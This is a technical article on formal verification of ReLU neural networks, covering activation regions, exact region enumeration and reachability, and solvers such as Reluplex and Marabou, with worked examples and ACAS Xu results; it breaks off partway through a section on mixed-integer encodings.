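# Formal verification of ReLU networks and its use for exact piecewise-linear analysis

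## ReLU networks as piecewise-linear functions

A ReLU network is a neural network whose neurons apply the nonlinear function max(0, z) to a weighted sum of their inputs. This function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Because its graph consists of two straight pieces, the network as a whole is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into finitely many flat-sided pieces and on each of them the output is exactly a linear function plus a constant. Formal verification uses this structure to prove statements about infinitely many inputs at once, for instance that an image classifier gives the same label to every image that differs only slightly from a given one.

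ReLU is short for rectified linear unit. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz et al., 2023) traces its use in neural networks to a 2010 paper by Nair and Hinton. ReLU replaced the smooth S-shaped functions of earlier networks partly because networks with this simpler function performed competitively in experiments. It also happened to make networks easier to reason about.

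### How the layers collapse

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, with no loops. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds them up, and adds a constant, its bias. The result z is the neuron's pre-activation, and the neuron outputs ReLU(z). The last layer skips the ReLU. With two hidden layers, meaning layers between the input and the output, the network computes

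f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where the matrices W hold the weights, the vectors b hold the biases, and ReLU acts on each entry separately.

Without the ReLUs, this expression would multiply out to a single affine map, a linear function plus a constant, however many layers it had. Only the ReLUs make the network nonlinear, and each has two modes. A neuron is on at a given input if its pre-activation is above 0, and off otherwise. An input's activation pattern lists which neurons are on and which are off, and an activation region is the set of all inputs that share a pattern. These definitions follow *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025). Counting a neuron as off when its pre-activation is exactly 0 is a convention, and some authors leave inputs where this happens out of every region.

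Now fix a pattern. A neuron that is on outputs z, and a neuron that is off outputs 0, so each ReLU amounts to multiplication by 1 or by 0. Put these ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix D₁ for the first hidden layer and D₂ for the second, with zeros everywhere else. The formula becomes

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃ = Tx + t,

with T = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and t = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃. The layers have collapsed into one affine map. The same multiplication works for any number of layers.

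This map agrees with the network only where the assumed pattern is the true one, and that region is defined by linear inequalities on x. The first layer's pre-activations are affine in x whatever the pattern, so requiring one of them to be above 0, or to be at most 0, is a single linear inequality on x. Where all the first layer's inequalities hold, its outputs are also affine in x. The second layer's pre-activations are then affine in x as well, and each adds another linear inequality. Stargalla and colleagues turn this argument into a proof by induction over the layers.

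Each activation pattern gives one linear inequality per hidden neuron, and the inputs that satisfy all of these finitely many inequalities form a polyhedron. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) gives this result for networks of any depth. Some patterns have no region because their inequalities contradict each other. Where two regions meet, their affine maps may differ, but they give the same value on the shared boundary because the network's output is continuous.

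The argument also applies beyond plain layered networks. Huchette and colleagues point out that convolutional layers, the standard building block for images, are a special case of the layers in a plain network, and that extra neurons can reproduce connections that skip a layer. The operation max(x, y), common in image networks, equals ReLU(x − y) + y. Softmax, which turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities, is not piecewise linear, but it preserves the order of the scores, so an analysis of which class scores highest can omit it.

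### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons and one output:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

s = c − h₁ − h₂

An input is assigned to class A if its score s is positive and to class B otherwise. The constant c is 2.5 for now. Both inputs range over [−1, 1], so the input box is a square centred on the origin.

The first neuron switches on and off along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 and the second along x₁ − x₂ = 0. These are the two diagonals of the square, and they cut it into four triangles, one for each activation pattern. In the top triangle, for example, z₁ is positive and z₂ is not. There h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = 0, so the score is c − x₁ − x₂. The other three maps come out the same way:

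| Triangle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Inequalities | Score s | Lowest score for c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | on | on | x₁ + x₂ > 0, x₁ − x₂ > 0 | c − 2x₁ | 0.5, on the edge x₁ = 1 |
| Top | on | off | x₁ + x₂ > 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | c − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5, at (1, 1) |
| Bottom | off | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ > 0 | c − x₁ + x₂ | 0.5, at (1, −1) |
| Left | off | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | c | 2.5, everywhere |

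(Authors use the related term "linear region" in several incompatible senses, though all the common ones give four here.)

Each value in the last column is the minimum of an affine function over a polyhedron. Finding it is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard methods solve quickly. Hinz and van de Geer (2020) observe in *Deep ReLU Programming* that minimising a ReLU network over any one of its regions always takes this form. The lowest of the four minima is 0.5, which is positive, so solving these four small linear programs proves that every point of the box belongs to class A.

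Both neurons are unstable over this box, meaning that each is on at some points and off at others. Neither is unstable over the smaller box with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2. This box lies entirely inside the right-hand triangle, where the network computes the single map c − 2x₁, so that map is enough to answer any question about the network's output there.

Deeper networks have a more complicated geometry. Hinz and van de Geer take the same two neurons and feed them into a third, in a second hidden layer, with pre-activation h₁ + h₂ − 1. Three neurons allow eight patterns, but only seven occur: when the first two neurons are off, the third has pre-activation −1 and cannot be on. The third neuron's boundary is no longer a straight line, either. It runs along x₁ = 1/2 on the right, and where it meets each diagonal it turns by 45 degrees, continuing along x₁ + x₂ = 1 at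 the top and x₁ − x₂ = 1 at the bottom. (This is also the line that separates class A from class B in the original network if c = 1.)

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, show that boundaries behave like this in general, apart from exceptional choices of weights. First-layer neurons switch on or off along hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional counterparts of lines. A later neuron's boundary is flat inside each activation region of the earlier layers and can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary. Every activation region is still convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

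### Verification queries

A verification query is the question of whether a network maps every input in a given set to an output that meets a given condition. The most studied case is local robustness, where the set contains every input close to a chosen one and the condition is that the predicted class stays the same. "Close" usually means that each feature may move by at most ε, so the input set is a box. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) allows other measures of distance, but a box is practical because its limits are linear inequalities, the same kind of constraint that describes a region.

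The question about the small network is a local robustness query with input (0, 0) and ε = 1. The score at (0, 0) is 2.5, so the network predicts class A, and the proof shows that it does so throughout the box. With more than two classes, a verifier subtracts each other class's score from the predicted class's score and tries to prove that the smallest difference stays above zero over the whole box. In the example, s serves as this difference.

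Some verifiers return more than a yes or a no. Liu and colleagues distinguish those that compute the largest disturbance the prediction can withstand from those that compute the full set of possible outputs. For the small network, the scores over the box fill the interval from 0.5 to 2.5. Over a box of radius ε, the lowest score is 2.5 − 2ε, so the prediction stays class A for every ε below 1.25.

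Testing gives much weaker assurance because each test covers only one input. If c were 1.99, the lowest score would be −0.01, and class A would fail in a thin sliver along the right edge, covering about 0.25% of the square. A hundred random test points would all miss the sliver more than 75% of the time.

In practice a verifier usually looks for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard language for writing such queries. A query file declares the network's inputs and outputs and lists assertions about them, while the network is stored in a separate file. For the small network the assertions would be −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 and s ≤ 0, which together describe a counterexample. If no input satisfies all of them, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds, as it does when c = 2.5. When c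 = 1.5, the point (1, 0) satisfies them because its score is −0.5, which anyone can confirm by running the network once.

A proof offers no such quick check, so much depends on whether the verifier can be trusted. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Checking every region, as in the table, is both sound and complete, but n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, and the verification problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Many verifiers therefore compute looser bounds on the output, which take less computation. If the loose bounds satisfy the condition, the true outputs must satisfy it too, so the verifier is still sound. If the bounds don't satisfy it, the property may still be true, and the verifier has to return "unknown".

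Time limits also mean that a method that is complete in theory is often incomplete in practice. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) note in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that verifiers routinely stop after a set time on large models.

Verification researchers regard an "unknown" as a much smaller failure than a wrong answer. In the yearly competition between verifiers, a correct answer earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and an incorrect answer incurs a 150-point penalty (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

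Papers on verification define completeness differently. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier complete if it answers "true" whenever the property is true. Under this definition, a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" when it finds none is complete, although it is not sound. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a proof or a counterexample in finite time. This definition seems more useful, because failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the property holds. Szász and colleagues also stress that soundness and completeness guarantees normally apply to the network as a function on exact real numbers, while the deployed program rounds its calculations.

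Like safety engineers before them, people who want to explain what a network does have adopted these methods because a proof about a region covers every point in it, including those nobody sampled. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applies them to claims that a small part of a network accounts for some behaviour of the whole. Such a part may match the full network on every input a researcher tries and still differ from it after a tiny change to one of those inputs.

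## Listing activation regions exactly

The four regions of the small network are easy to find by eye, because two diagonals cut a square into four triangles. A network with 60 hidden neurons has about 10¹⁸ possible activation patterns, and when it has only a few input dimensions, almost none of these patterns occur for any input. An enumeration algorithm has to find the patterns that do occur without trying all the others.

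The basic tool for listing activation regions exactly is a linear program that tests whether a region is empty. Given an activation pattern's inequalities and the limits of the input box, a solver either finds a point that satisfies all of them or determines that none exists. Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024) call such a point a witness in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*.

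### Cutting cells layer by layer

One family of algorithms follows the network from input to output and cuts the box into smaller and smaller cells. It takes a network and a box, and it returns every pattern that occurs in the box. Drammis and colleagues' version runs as follows:

1. Start with the whole box as the only cell, and pick any point in it as the witness.
2. Take a neuron of the first layer. The witness lies on one side of its hyperplane, so that side of the cell is certainly not empty. Solve one linear program to see whether the cell also has points on the other side.
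3. If it does, replace the cell by two cells, each with its own witness. If not, keep the cell whole and record whether the neuron is on or off there.
4. Do the same with the layer's other neurons, in every cell.
5. For the next layer, work out each cell's own affine map from the input to the new pre-activations. This gives a different set of hyperplanes in each cell. Cut each cell with its own set, and continue to the last hidden layer.

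On the small network, neuron 1 needs one linear program and neuron 2 needs two, one for each half of the square. Hinz and van de Geer's third neuron needs four more, one for each triangle. Three of the triangles split, and the left-hand one stays whole because the solver finds no point there where the neuron is on. This gives seven regions after a total of seven linear programs.

Trying all eight patterns would have taken eight linear programs, which is hardly worse. The saving appears in larger networks. The algorithm tests only cells that exist, and each of these contains at least one final region, so the number of linear programs is at most the number of neurons times the number of regions, however many patterns are empty.

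Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021), in *DISCO Verification*, use a similar scheme. Their program goes neuron by neuron and uses the solver to check whether each of the neuron's two states is possible. When both are, it copies the list of constraints and passes one copy to a new process, so the work is easy to spread over many processors. The list of regions depends on the network and the box but not on the property under test, so a user can enumerate the regions once and then check several properties.

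### Walking from region to region

A program that finishes each layer before starting the next has no complete region until it finishes the last layer. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) instead starts from a single region and moves outward to its neighbours. It again takes a network and a box as input, and it returns the list of regions, each with its inequalities and affine map.

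1. Pick a point, run the network on it and record the activation pattern.
2. Compute the region's affine map and its inequalities, one per neuron.
3. Find out which inequalities are facets, meaning flat sides of the region. To test an inequality aᵀx ≤ b, remove it and maximise aᵀx subject to the others. If the maximum is at most b, the others already imply the inequality and it is redundant. If the maximum is larger, the inequality is a facet and another region lies behind it.
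4. Work out the pattern on the far side of each facet, and add it to a waiting list unless it has already turned up.
5. Take the next pattern from the list and repeat until the list is empty.

The search starts in the right-hand triangle of the small network, where both neurons' inequalities define facets. Crossing x₁ + x₂ = 0 turns neuron 1 off and leads to the bottom triangle, and crossing x₁ − x₂ = 0 turns neuron 2 off and leads to the top one. Both border the left-hand triangle, whose facets lead only to regions already on the list. The right-hand and left-hand triangles touch only at the origin, so they are not neighbours. The method finds every region because a chain of shared facets connects any two regions.

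Crossing a facet usually flips one neuron, but sometimes more. Suppose a second-layer neuron has pre-activation h₁. It is on exactly where neuron 1 is on, so both neurons flip at the same boundary. A program that flipped only neuron 1 would arrive at a pattern that no input has. Vincent and Schwager prove that a neuron keeps its state unless its boundary coincides with the facet or its pre-activation is constantly zero. In those cases, the program has to set the neuron's state again. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, assume that such coincidences don't occur. They have probability zero if the weights are random, but a hand-built network can easily contain them.

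Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by nesting the search. Their algorithm searches the regions that the first layer creates, and inside each of these it searches the pieces that the second layer creates, and so on. During each search the earlier layers' states are fixed, so flipping a neuron cannot change the other inequalities that matter at that level. Before each search the algorithm also discards every hyperplane that does not cross the area being searched. For the small network and the box entirely inside its right-hand triangle, this check discards both hyperplanes, and the search ends after one region. In one of the paper's examples, a network with 20 hidden neurons has 91 regions in the square [−1, 1]² and 8 in a smaller box inside it.

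Gaines and Bi prove that with d inputs the average region has at most 2d facets, whatever the network's width and depth, which limits how many neighbours such a walk finds per region on average. Every facet borders two regions, so the average is twice the number of facets divided by the number of regions, and it is enough to show that the total number of facets is at most d times the number of regions. The proof adds the neurons one at a time. If a new neuron's boundary consists of m flat pieces, each piece cuts one region in two, which adds m regions. The pieces themselves are m new facets, and the boundary also cuts some old facets in two along the edges where its pieces meet. Since the boundary is a similar structure with one dimension fewer, there are at most (d − 1)m of these edges. The new neuron therefore adds m regions and at most m + (d − 1)m = dm facets, which keeps the ratio of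 facets to regions at or below d.

In a network with 500 neurons and 5 inputs, each region is described by 500 inequalities but has at most ten neighbours on average. The program still has to identify the rest, at least 490 on average, as redundant. Vincent and Schwager report that a quick comparison with the region's bounding box can remove as many as 90% of the redundant inequalities before the exact test.

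The method can also stop early, reporting an unsafe input as soon as it reaches a region that contains one. On networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, it found unsafe inputs faster than a leading layer-by-layer method. It needs less memory too, since it only has to keep each finished region's pattern of ones and zeros.

### Counting with an integer solver

Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, use a general-purpose solver for the search. They describe the network over a bounded input set as a mixed-integer program, in which a 0–1 variable represents each neuron's state and linear constraints tie it to the pre-activation. Each region then corresponds to a different assignment of these variables (*How Could Polyhedral Theory Harness Deep Learning?*, 2018). A solver normally stops at the best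 solution. To count the regions, Serra and colleagues have it resume its search in the same tree of cases after each solution until no new assignment is left.

If the encoding allows a neuron with pre-activation exactly 0 to count as either on or off, the solver may count inputs on a boundary more than once. For example, two identical neurons are always on together or off together, so there are two regions, but this encoding accepts all four on/off assignments because any combination is allowed on the shared boundary. Requiring every neuron marked "on" to have a strictly positive pre-activation removes the two false assignments.

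Huchette and colleagues consider the approach impractical for large networks because solvers generally count solutions one by one. They also mention a version by Cai and colleagues that counts only the regions on a flat slice of the input space that passes through chosen samples.

### Carrying sets to the output

Exact reachability works with the same cells but keeps track of where the network sends them. Given a set of inputs, it computes the exact set of outputs. Liu and colleagues describe an early version called ExactReach, which represents the sets at every layer as unions of polytopes (bounded polyhedra). Newer tools mostly use star sets. A star set consists of all points

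p + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ,

where p is a fixed centre, the v's are fixed vectors, and the coefficients α may take any values that satisfy a given list of linear inequalities. This form suits neural networks because an affine layer changes only p and the v's. The program multiplies them by the weight matrix, adds the bias to p, and leaves the inequalities alone.

*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) describes the exact algorithm. After the affine step, the program processes the layer's neurons one at a time. If a neuron is on throughout the set, nothing changes. If it is off throughout, its coordinate becomes 0. If it is unstable, the program makes two copies of the set, adds one inequality to each, and sets the coordinate to 0 in the copy where the neuron is off. After the last layer, the union of the resulting sets is the exact output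 set.

For the small network, let p be the origin and let α₁ and α₂ be the inputs, each between −1 and 1. The affine step turns the input square into the set of points (α₁ + α₂, α₁ − α₂). Both neurons are unstable, so the program splits twice and ends with four stars, one for each triangle. With c = 2.5, the star from the left-hand triangle gives the single score 2.5, and each of the other three covers the scores from 0.5 to 2.5. Because the inequalities still refer to the original inputs, the program can also find every input that produces an unsafe output by adding the inequalities that describe the unsafe outputs, whereas most verifiers return a single counterexample.

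A layer with n neurons can turn one set into as many as 2ⁿ, according to *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), so it helps to know which neurons are really unstable. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) applies stars to images and computes exact ranges only for neurons where a split may occur, because exact ranges also take a lot of computation. The exact method is still often infeasible for very large networks or high-dimensional inputs, according to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026). Approximate versions avoid the splits by replacing both branches with one larger set.

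Two verifiers built on star sets, nnenum and NNV, took part in the 2025 verification competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reprints the teams' descriptions, in which both tools try other methods before exact analysis. NNV tests a fixed number of sample inputs to find a counterexample, then propagates loose sets, then tighter ones, and uses exact stars only if the property is still undecided. The nnenum tool also uses several levels of approximation, and its team says that it remains complete. NNV came fifth of seven and nnenum sixth. The winner, α,β-CROWN, relies mainly on bounding many regions at once.

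### Answering queries with the list

Once a program has listed the regions, it can answer a robustness query by solving one linear program for each region and each rival class, as in the small network's table. If any of these linear programs has a minimum that is not positive, the point where it occurs is a counterexample. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives a running-time guarantee for this method on networks with a single hidden layer. The time grows polynomially with the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed, but exponentially with the number of inputs.

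Some questions can be answered without a linear program. Xu and colleagues check whether a network's output always falls as one feature rises, which can be determined from the signs of that feature's coefficients. In the small network's four regions, the coefficient of x₁ is −2, −1, −1 and 0, so raising x₁ never raises the score. The coefficient of x₂ is −1 in the top triangle and +1 in the bottom one, so raising x₂ can lower or raise the score.

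Walking outward from an input can also find the distance to the nearest change of class, without a given box. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) does this with an algorithm called GeoCert. It keeps a queue of facets ordered by their distance from the input and always takes the nearest one. If that facet lies on the decision boundary, the search ends. Otherwise, the algorithm enters the region behind the facet and adds that region's facets to the queue, including any part of the decision boundary inside the region.

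This example uses the small network with c = 1, lets the inputs range over the whole plane, and starts at (−0.4, 0) in the left-hand region. Distance is the largest change in either input, so the points within a given distance of the start form a box.

- The region's two facets are both 0.2 away. Crossing them leads to the top and bottom regions, each of which contains a stretch of decision boundary at distance 0.7.
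- The nearest facets now in the queue lead from the top and bottom regions into the right-hand one, at distance 0.4. The decision boundary there is the line x₁ = 1/2, which is 0.9 away.
- The nearest item left is a decision boundary at 0.7, so this is the answer. One of the nearest inputs on it is (0.3, 0.7).

The smallest distance in the queue is always a proven lower bound on the answer, so a user who stops the program early still has a valid guarantee. In the example, this bound rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.7. Jordan and colleagues improve the early bounds by estimating how fast the network's scores can change. This lets the search start from a useful value and skip regions where the classifier is very confident.

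On small networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, GeoCert and a mixed-integer solver found the same average distances over 128 images, as two exact methods should. GeoCert was slower every time, taking 1.3 seconds against the solver's 0.9 on a network with 70 hidden neurons, and 4.0 against 0.7 on one with 40. Neither method could finish within five minutes on a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each, but GeoCert found a higher lower bound in every example, such as 2.25 against 2.0. This comparison somewhat favors GeoCert, because the solver tried only the distances 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and could not have reported 2.25.

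### Six meanings of "linear region"

Published counts of regions are hard to compare because authors define regions differently. Stargalla and colleagues identify six definitions in common use and compare them on a network with two inputs, x and y, and six hidden neurons in two layers. The network computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), which equals 0 where x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, −x where 0 < x < y, and −y everywhere else.

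| Definition | What it counts | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | Every set of inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | Only activation regions with the full dimension of the input space | 5 |
| Convex region | The fewest convex polyhedra, fitted together face to face, with one affine formula on each | 4 |
| Open connected region | The largest connected open sets with one affine formula | 3 |
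| Closed connected region | The largest connected closed sets of full dimension with one affine formula | 3 |
| Affine region | The largest sets of full dimension with one affine formula, connected or not | 3 |

Two of the seven activation regions are the left and right halves of the line y = 0. They have no area, so the second definition drops them. The formula −y holds on three of the remaining five regions. These three form one connected area with an inward corner, which takes two convex pieces to cover. Counting the two convex pieces instead of the three regions reduces the total from 5 to 4, and counting the connected area as one region reduces it to 3.

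The last three definitions agree in this example, but they can differ in others. A closed region may include a thin line that runs through other regions and joins two areas that would count as separate open regions. Stargalla and colleagues prove that each of the six counts in the table is always at least as large as the next, and can be strictly larger. They also trace several small errors in earlier papers to mixed-up definitions. The choice of definition hardly matters for verification, because the proper activation regions and their edges cover every input. Since the network is continuous, checking these regions is enough.

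### How many regions there are

Drammis and colleagues cite a classical formula for the first layer. In a space with d dimensions, n hyperplanes create at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

cells, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two neurons and two inputs this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, as in the small network. For a fixed d the sum grows like nᵈ. Each later layer can cut every existing cell into at most that many pieces again, so a network of L layers, of which L − 1 are hidden, has at most on the order of n^((L−1)d) regions.

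Trained networks have far fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick drew attention to the gap in 2019, and Vincent and Schwager give Nᵈ as a better empirical estimate, where N is the total number of hidden neurons. Depth no longer appears in the exponent. Gaines and Bi trained networks on artificial clustering problems and listed every region, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows their averages for four inputs and hidden layers of 16 neurons, next to two values calculated from the formula above.

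| Hidden layers | Regions found by Gaines and Bi | One layer with the same total number of neurons | Upper bound, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 223,000 | 213,053 | 16 billion |
| 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 40 trillion |

The counts are close to what a single wide layer would produce, so in these networks extra layers added regions only by adding neurons. With five inputs, the four-layer networks had about 5 million regions, fewer than the 8.3 million of a single layer with 64 neurons. The networks were small and trained on an easy task, and specially constructed deep networks do have exponentially many regions.

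The bound is less helpful for images, because it grows like nᵈ only if the network has few inputs. If a layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, the formula gives 2ⁿ, and most patterns may occur. Drammis and colleagues studied this case with networks that had two hidden layers of 11, 13 or 15 neurons each. They trained the networks on 15 classes of EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, using images of 14 × 14, 21 × 21 or 28 × 28 pixels. Then they listed the regions with 99 parallel workers, giving each worker one first-layer pattern at a time.

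The largest networks had only 30 hidden neurons but over a hundred million regions, roughly a tenth of the 2³⁰ conceivable patterns. Adding two neurons to each layer multiplied both the number of regions and the run time by about ten, while larger images made less difference. For one network with two layers of 15 neurons, the 2¹⁵ tasks took 43 seconds each on average. This comes to about 390 hours of computing, or four hours if all 99 workers stay busy. Some tasks took much longer than others because the second layer cuts a first-layer region into more pieces when more first-layer neurons are on.

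Gaines and Bi tried to list the regions of a network with 128 hidden neurons and 8 inputs, trained on real data to predict Californian house prices, but there were too many and they stopped the search at 8 million. Restricting the search to a box helps, but Vincent and Schwager report that networks with only a few hundred neurons can still have between 100,000 and a million regions in a given input set. They know of no method that accurately estimates the number without listing the regions, so a user cannot tell beforehand how long an enumeration will take.

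## Exact solvers, their proofs and rounding error

A verifier can answer a single query without listing every region. It can encode the network and the query's assertions as one set of constraints and pass them to a solver, which searches for a counterexample. The solver still has to account for neurons that may be on or off, but it can often rule out many activation patterns after fixing only a few neurons.

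### Reluplex

The first dedicated tools of this kind could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) handled networks with 300 neurons by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs.

Simplex works on linear equations whose variables each have a lower and an upper limit. It picks values for some of the variables and calculates the rest from the equations. If a calculated variable falls outside its limits, the algorithm brings it back by changing a picked variable that can still move in the needed direction without leaving its own limits. This step is called a "pivot" because the two variables swap roles in the equations. The search ends when every variable is within its limits, or when one is outside them and no picked variable can be changed to correct it, which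 means the constraints contradict each other.

A ReLU is not a linear equation, so Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, the pre-activation z and the output h. The equations tie z to the previous layer and h to the next one, but at first nothing forces h to equal ReLU(z). The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with all picked variables at 0 and calculate the others.
2. If a variable is outside its limits, correct it with a simplex step. If no correction is possible, this case contains no counterexample.
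3. When all limits hold, look for a neuron whose h differs from ReLU(z). If there is none, the current values are a counterexample. Otherwise change h to fit z, or z to fit h, and go back to step 2.
4. If the same neuron has needed five repairs, split the problem into one case where the neuron is on and one where it is off, and continue with each.

The table shows one possible run on the small network with c = 1.5, where a counterexample must have s ≤ 0. The equations z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and s = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂ hold in every row.

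| Step | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | s | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | s is above 0 |
| Raise h₁ until s is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | h₁ should be 0 |
| Raise x₁ until z₁ fits h₁ | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | x₁ is above 1, h₂ should be 1.5 |
| Lower x₁ to 1, raise x₂ to keep z₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | h₂ should be 0.5 |
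| Raise h₂ to fit z₂, let s fall | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | nothing |

The run ends with the counterexample (1, 0.5) and never has to split.

With c = 2.5 there is no counterexample, so repairs can't succeed and the algorithm has to split. Suppose it splits on neuron 1. If neuron 1 is off, h₁ is 0. Since z₂ = x₁ − x₂ is at most 2 in the box, h₂ is also at most 2, so the score is at least 0.5. This covers the bottom and left triangles together, without a split on neuron 2. If neuron 1 is on, the algorithm also has to split on neuron 2, and the score is at least 0.5 in both cases. The proof therefore needs three cases, one fewer than the number of regions in the list.

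Deriving limits like h₂ ≤ 2 from the equations matters much more in larger networks, because a tighter limit can show that a neuron is always on or always off in the current case. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled all the others. The program also checks which splits a contradiction depends on. If it finds a contradiction after eight nested splits that already followed from the first five, it can undo the last three at once.

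### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and both aircraft's speeds. Its five outputs score the possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

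Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on these networks, with mixed results:

- Two properties say that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks concerned, in about 8 hours and 3.5 hours in total.
- Another property puts a limit on the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks after 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four.
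- For one network, Reluplex found an input where the advice after "weak left" was neither "weak left" nor "clear of conflict", although the vertical separation was large. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy with the lookup table there, and the developers planned to retrain the network.
- Reluplex ran out of time on the question of whether one network ever advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

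Robustness queries took much longer on larger boxes. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds with ε = 0.01 and about four hours with ε = 0.1.

Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simpler queries. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The optimisation program Gurobi solved three within the four-hour limit. Four SMT solvers, which combine logical case analysis with arithmetic, each solved at most two.

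### Marabou

Marabou, the successor to the Reluplex prototype, began as a new implementation of the same procedure with its own simplex engine. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that no longer uses Reluplex by default. The replacement, DeepSoI, adds up how far all the neurons are from satisfying h = ReLU(z) and tries to reduce the total to zero, whereas Reluplex repairs one neuron at a time. In the fourth row of the table above, the total is 0.5, all of it from neuron 2. If the search gets stuck, the program splits on the neuron that has affected the total most.

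Marabou 2.0 also bounds all neurons layer by layer before each new case, using the bound propagation methods of incomplete verifiers. It can pass the whole problem to Gurobi. Wu and colleagues tested it on 745 queries and found it at least twice as fast as an early version of Marabou on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou 2.0 came second overall and first among the tools that ran without a graphics processor.

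Many applications require a series of similar queries about one network, for example about smaller and smaller boxes around the same input. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory to Marabou for such series. When the solver finds that a combination of on and off ReLU states contains no counterexample, it records the combination. If a later query has a smaller input set and the same or a stricter output condition, the solver can skip that combination because it still contains no counterexample. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

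### One 0/1 variable per unstable neuron

Mixed-integer programs, which can count regions, can also answer queries, and the solver needs no special rules for ReLUs. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z always lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The encoding adds a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

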